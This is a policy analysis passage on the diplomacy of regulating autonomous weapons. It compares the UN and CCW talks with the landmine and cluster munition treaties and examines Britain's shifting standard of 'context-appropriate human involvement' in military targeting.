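Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports the latest result. The vote totals hardly changed, but the requests became more demanding. The 2023 resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to report on states' views, while the 2026 resolution called for negotiations. The United States voted for the first two resolutions and, under a new administration, against the next two. India voted against the 2023 resolution but has not voted against one since. China abstained in 2023 and has never voted against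 one.

General Assembly resolutions on disarmament are recommendations, but the Assembly can also host treaty negotiations or adopt a treaty by vote. In 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus on an arms trade treaty, the Assembly adopted the text within days. Opponents of rules on autonomous weapons have tried to keep it from taking a similar route. Stop Killer Robots (2024) accused a few states, most of them with an interest in developing the weapons, of drastically weakening the 2024 resolution and keeping formal work inside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

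### What worked for landmines

The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions faced the same consensus rule and got their treaties outside the CCW. In 1996 the CCW's members agreed to restrict mines but not to ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 and sign a ban on anti-personnel mines, and 122 did. The United States had joined the final talks but left when it could not get an exception for Korea. Norway began a similar process on cluster munitions in 2007, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin the following year.

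Both treaties concern objects that an inspector can recognise. An anti-personnel mine is one designed to explode when a person comes near it or touches it. Cluster munitions were harder to define, but negotiators could still use physical features. The treaty exempts munitions with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. Diplomats thus counted a weapon's ability to find its own target in its favour, because it made the weapon less indiscriminate.

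Campaigners against landmines could introduce diplomats to people who had lost legs to them, often years after a war had ended. Victims of AI-enabled weapons are harder to identify, because a wreck or crater seldom shows who or what chose the target. This may be changing. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) mentions a fully autonomous Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in that war.

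A rule about human judgement gives inspectors no physical object to check, because the only difference between an autonomous drone and a semi-autonomous one may be a software setting. An inspector would have to examine the software, and a state could change it after the visit. The software would show only whether a person had to approve each strike, not how carefully anyone did so. War on the Rocks cites reports that officers in the Gaza war spent about 20 seconds reviewing a target that AI had identified, a review that would have satisfied a treaty requiring only human approval.

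Verification was weak for landmines too, since treaty members mostly report on themselves. But mines stay in the ground, where deminers can identify them, and states can invite witnesses to watch them destroy their stocks. By contrast, evidence about a targeting decision usually stays in classified logs.

The mine ban affected countries that never joined it. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. In 2014 President Obama limited their use to Korea, President Trump lifted that limit in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022. The last American maker of cluster bombs, Textron, announced in 2016 that it would stop producing them. But Biden sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved anti-personnel mines for it the next year, putting the needs of an ally at war above the stigma attached to these weapons.

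Some countries have also left the treaties banning cluster munitions and anti-personnel landmines. Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland ceased to be parties to the landmine treaty. All five border Russia and had concluded that they might need the weapons. Many armed forces already want autonomous weapons, so a treaty restricting them would face the same military demand from the start.

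A government in danger does not always oppose rules, however. Ukraine uses drones that can find targets by themselves, yet it was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol in Geneva, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). It may expect a protocol to permit the weapons it uses, or expect Russia to block one anyway.

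### Promises about nuclear command

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their political statement is not legally binding, provides for no inspection, and leaves open how far AI may shape the warnings and options a president sees. China's agreement was new, but American policy already went further. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review had promised to keep a person in the loop for the steps that inform the decision as well as those that carry it out.

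In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. It goes further than the Lima statement because it also covers the systems around the decision to use those weapons. But it is also non-binding, and several nuclear-armed states opposed it. By contrast, the US Senate's defence bill contains a ban on AI-initiated launches that would bind American officials if it became law.

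### Britain's flexible formula

Britain takes part in the Geneva talks but has not led the push for a treaty, so it is a fair test of how much the talks can change a country's policy. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence published *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". In *New UK government position on autonomous weapons*, Article 36 welcomed that Britain had accepted a limit and dropped its old definition of full autonomy, but found that the policy lacked detail.

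In December 2023, a House of Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution*, a report that asked the government to define autonomous weapons, ensure human control throughout a system's life, give Parliament better oversight and lead efforts to keep AI out of nuclear command. The government replied in February 2024 that it was already cautious and would not adopt an official definition. It promised that Britain's nuclear weapons would remain under human political control.

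In November 2024 Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, internal rules that cover AI across defence, including the decision-support software that US Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Their standard, according to the Australian Army's professional development site, The Cove, is "appropriate human oversight", which is as vague as the American one.

In 2026 several reports suggested that Britain was loosening its policy. The armed forces minister, Al Carns, told the *Financial Times* that commanders must be able to remove people from the process when necessary, because adversaries would not observe the same limits. But according to in.gr's *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), he also said that this did not contradict government policy. On 30 June the government published its Defence Investment Plan. According to the aviation blog MiGFlug's *The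 UK’s Drones Won’t Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026), the plan said that at least some future weapons would make targeting decisions without a person authorising each strike.

Ministers' answers to Parliament confirm the spending but not a new rule on targets. A July answer (UK Parliament, 2026) puts investment in autonomous systems at more than £5 billion over four years. In February, the defence minister Luke Pollard (2026) told members in *Defence* that any system supporting targeting needs context-appropriate human involvement, and that people cannot delegate responsibility for using force to machines. He repeated this position after the Geneva conference, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*.

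The formula in Britain's 2022 policy, like the American standard, does not require anyone to approve each strike. Britain could therefore field the weapons that MiGFlug describes, and so loosen human control in practice, without changing the policy's wording.

Meanwhile, in January 2026 the UK Ministry of Defence named 26 companies to develop decision-support tools, mainly for Asgard, a programme to help the army find and strike targets more quickly, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* reports that a new £100 million military AI taskforce has exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls, and that the ministry has replaced its AI ethics panel with a group of expert advisers. Drone Wars UK campaigns against such weapons, and the new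 group is not necessarily weaker than the old panel. But the programme to speed up targeting has contracts and a budget, while officials can still interpret the standard of human involvement case by case.

### What slow talks can still change

Defenders of the Geneva process reply that the talks can be useful even without a treaty, because they can settle definitions that national officials may then copy into their own rules. After years of argument between governments over the term, Russia and the United States have now accepted a common description of lethal autonomous weapons, so a legislator who wants a national law no longer has to invent one. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), the experts' March draft referred to a "chain of human command and control", which is close to how officers describe their own work.

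Britain's position has also changed. The government abandoned a definition that covered almost nothing. It used to consider existing law sufficient, but has joined a consensus to examine whether the law needs developing. The talks were not the only cause, since British officials also had domestic critics and were writing a wider AI policy in 2022. However, regular meetings gave officials a reason to state a position and gave campaigners a text to criticise.

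Public expectations may also restrain governments. Pentagon officials keep promising that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, although their policy on autonomous weapons does not require it. Carns insisted that he was not contradicting British policy. They all presumably expect voters to dislike leaving such decisions to machines. These promises can embarrass a minister after a bad strike, but they do not require a commander to give the reviewing officer more than 20 seconds.
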